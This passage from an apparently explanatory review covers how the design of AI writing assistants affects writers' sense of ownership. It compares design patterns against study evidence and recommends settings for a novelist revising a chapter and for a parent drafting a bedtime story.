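| Pattern | In their editor | Did the experiment test it? | Cost or limit they acknowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-demand help | Suggestions appear after a click | No, all the AI help worked this way | Writers may forget that help is available |
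| Short suggestions | One sentence at most | No, all suggestions were short | Long texts need many requests |
| Anchoring in the writer's voice | Suggestions imitate a writing sample | Yes, with randomly assigned groups | Writers hand over private text, and the style may not suit the task |
| Audience support | "Emma" acts as a style and tone coach | Only together with one type of text, the cover letter | A badly chosen persona can backfire |
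| Marking of AI text | Suggestions stay grey until accepted | No, all suggestions were grey | The mark disappears on acceptance |

Zhang and colleagues support the untested patterns by pointing out that writers' sense of ownership fell with AI help but did not disappear, which would also be true if the patterns had no effect. They acknowledge this, and describe the patterns as practical guidance that also draws on earlier research.

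In Dhillon and colleagues' essay experiment, people felt less ownership when the tool suggested paragraphs than when it suggested sentences, which supports keeping suggestions short. The evidence on timing is mixed. Lehmann and colleagues' participants disliked text that appeared automatically, but Yoshida and colleagues detected no loss of ownership when a tool offered help unprompted but showed only a dot. Whether writers request the help may matter less than whether they can ignore it.

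Audience support has the least evidence behind it, because writers felt almost as little ownership with Emma as with the ordinary assistant. Zhang and colleagues noticed that Emma gave the letters a steady, encouraging attitude but not the writer's own voice. A coach like this is of little use to a novelist if it makes every narrator sound keen.

They also suggest three features for future tools. A live meter of the AI's share of the draft would resemble Plotania's display, so designers should expect some writers to adjust their writing to change the reading. A "hold my voice" setting would let writers choose how closely the tool imitates them. A "rephrase in my voice" button would restyle a suggestion whose idea the writer likes. This could help writers who care mainly about ideas, but novelists who care about their sentences would still be letting the tool write them.

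### Who minds which cost?

A drawback that hardly matters to one writer can lead another to reject the design. The last column of the table is a judgement based on how each design works, because the studies did not compare these groups of writers.

| Design | What the writer gives up | Who would probably mind most |
|---|---|---|
| Comments attached to passages | Ease | Someone who wants the text finished tonight |
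| Settings with no effect | An accurate idea of their own control | Someone with a precise result in mind |
| Display of the AI's share | Peace of mind, and perhaps useful help | Someone who plans in detail and lets AI draft |
| Simulated readers | Concentration | Someone in the middle of a difficult scene |
| Refusals | The help they asked for | Someone with a deadline or a settled plan |
| Short suggestions on request | The speed of a full draft | Someone who dislikes drafting |
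| Imitation of the writer's style | Private writing samples | Someone with several narrators |
| A delayed submit button | A few seconds, or the work of a longer prompt | Someone who only needs a blurb |

Only the effort of using margin comments has been clearly measured, and only in eight-minute tasks. A drawback that seems small in a single session could lead a writer to abandon a tool halfway through a novel, or it could fade as the writer gets used to the tool.

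### Settings for a novelist revising chapter three

Suppose a novelist has drafted three chapters of the bicycle-shop story by hand. Something about the sisters' argument over the ledger in the third chapter feels wrong. The novelist cares about the sentences and has weeks to get them right.

| Setting | Choice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of help | Comments attached to passages, with no replacement wording | Moderate for control: a direct comparison, but with students and strangers' essays (*AnchoredAI*) |
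| Timing | On request, after the novelist has listed the problems they can see | Indirect: people who thought of their own arguments before using AI reported more ownership |
| Simulated readers | One, after a full revision of the chapter | Weak: small differences and interrupted flow (Hu and colleagues) |
| AI's share of the text | Hidden, with a record kept in the background | Weak: some writers found a live display upsetting (Hu and colleagues) |
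| Refusals | Off, unless the novelist sets a rule against rewrites | Interviews only (Qin and colleagues) |

The ban on replacement wording goes further than *AnchoredAI* did. The reason for it is van Nuenen's finding that models asked to improve personal stories changed the stories' voice even when told to preserve it. A comment such as "the older sister forgives her before she has read the ledger" identifies the problem and leaves the novelist to write the new line. The literary novelist whom Reza and colleagues interviewed wanted to keep control of how sentences are sculpted, and would probably prefer this too.

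A narrow question such as "Where does either sister know something she shouldn't?" might produce three comments, while "How can I improve this chapter?" could produce dozens. The novelist would still have to work harder than with a chatbot that returns a finished chapter, but for someone who wants the sentences to be their own, that work is most of the reason for revising. There is no evidence yet that the revised chapter would be better.

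The background record adds no work for the novelist during writing and could help if a publisher later asks how they used AI. Zhang and colleagues' text editor already kept one for research, logging each suggestion that people accepted.

### Settings for a hobbyist who wants a finished bedtime story

Suppose a parent who writes for fun wants a story of about 600 words that their child will enjoy hearing read aloud this evening. The parent would also like to feel that the story is partly their own. The tool should write the draft in this case. When ChatGPT drafted short stories for participants in Li and colleagues' study, they felt less ownership, but the researchers detected no loss of pride, enjoyment or satisfaction.

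The parent should supply the plot, and ideally details that only the family would know. For example, the prompt could be:

"Pim, a stuffed rabbit with one ear, is afraid of the washing machine. One night he falls into the laundry basket with Ada's red sock. The sock has been through the wash many times and tells him what to expect. They go round together. In the morning Pim is on the line in the sun, and he asks when they can go again."

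This is 63 words long, within the 50-to-100-word range that made a large difference to ownership in Joshi and Vogel's first experiment. The non-professional writers in *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* also tended to feel that a text was theirs if the ideas were their own.

But the stories in Joshi and Vogel's experiment were only 150 to 200 words long, and a longer story leaves more for the model to invent. The parent could divide the story into three scenes and write a prompt for each. The table's estimates of writing time use the averages from that experiment and assume that time increases in proportion to length.

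| Method | Writing time for 600 words | Ownership in the short-story experiment (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt of 50–100 words | 4 minutes | 3.90, but probably lower for a longer story |
| Three such prompts, one per scene | 12 minutes | 3.90 |
| Writing alone | 33 minutes | 6.29 |

Three prompts are a reasonable default. They save about 20 minutes compared with writing alone, and the parent decides what happens in every scene. Nobody in the experiment wrote a story in parts, so the ownership figure for this method is a guess based on the length of each part.

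The other settings are better left off. Margin comments would have the parent revising during what should be a pleasant evening, and a refusal to write would leave the child without a story. Showing how much the AI wrote would mostly repeat what the parent already knows, and could make them feel worse about it. Style imitation is optional, since a parent reading aloud can change any phrase that doesn't sound like them.

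After reading the draft, the parent might rewrite the one or two most important lines, such as what Pim says when the machine starts. The parent knows what will make Ada laugh, which is a better reason to edit than restoring a sense of ownership, because the evidence that editing does so is mixed.
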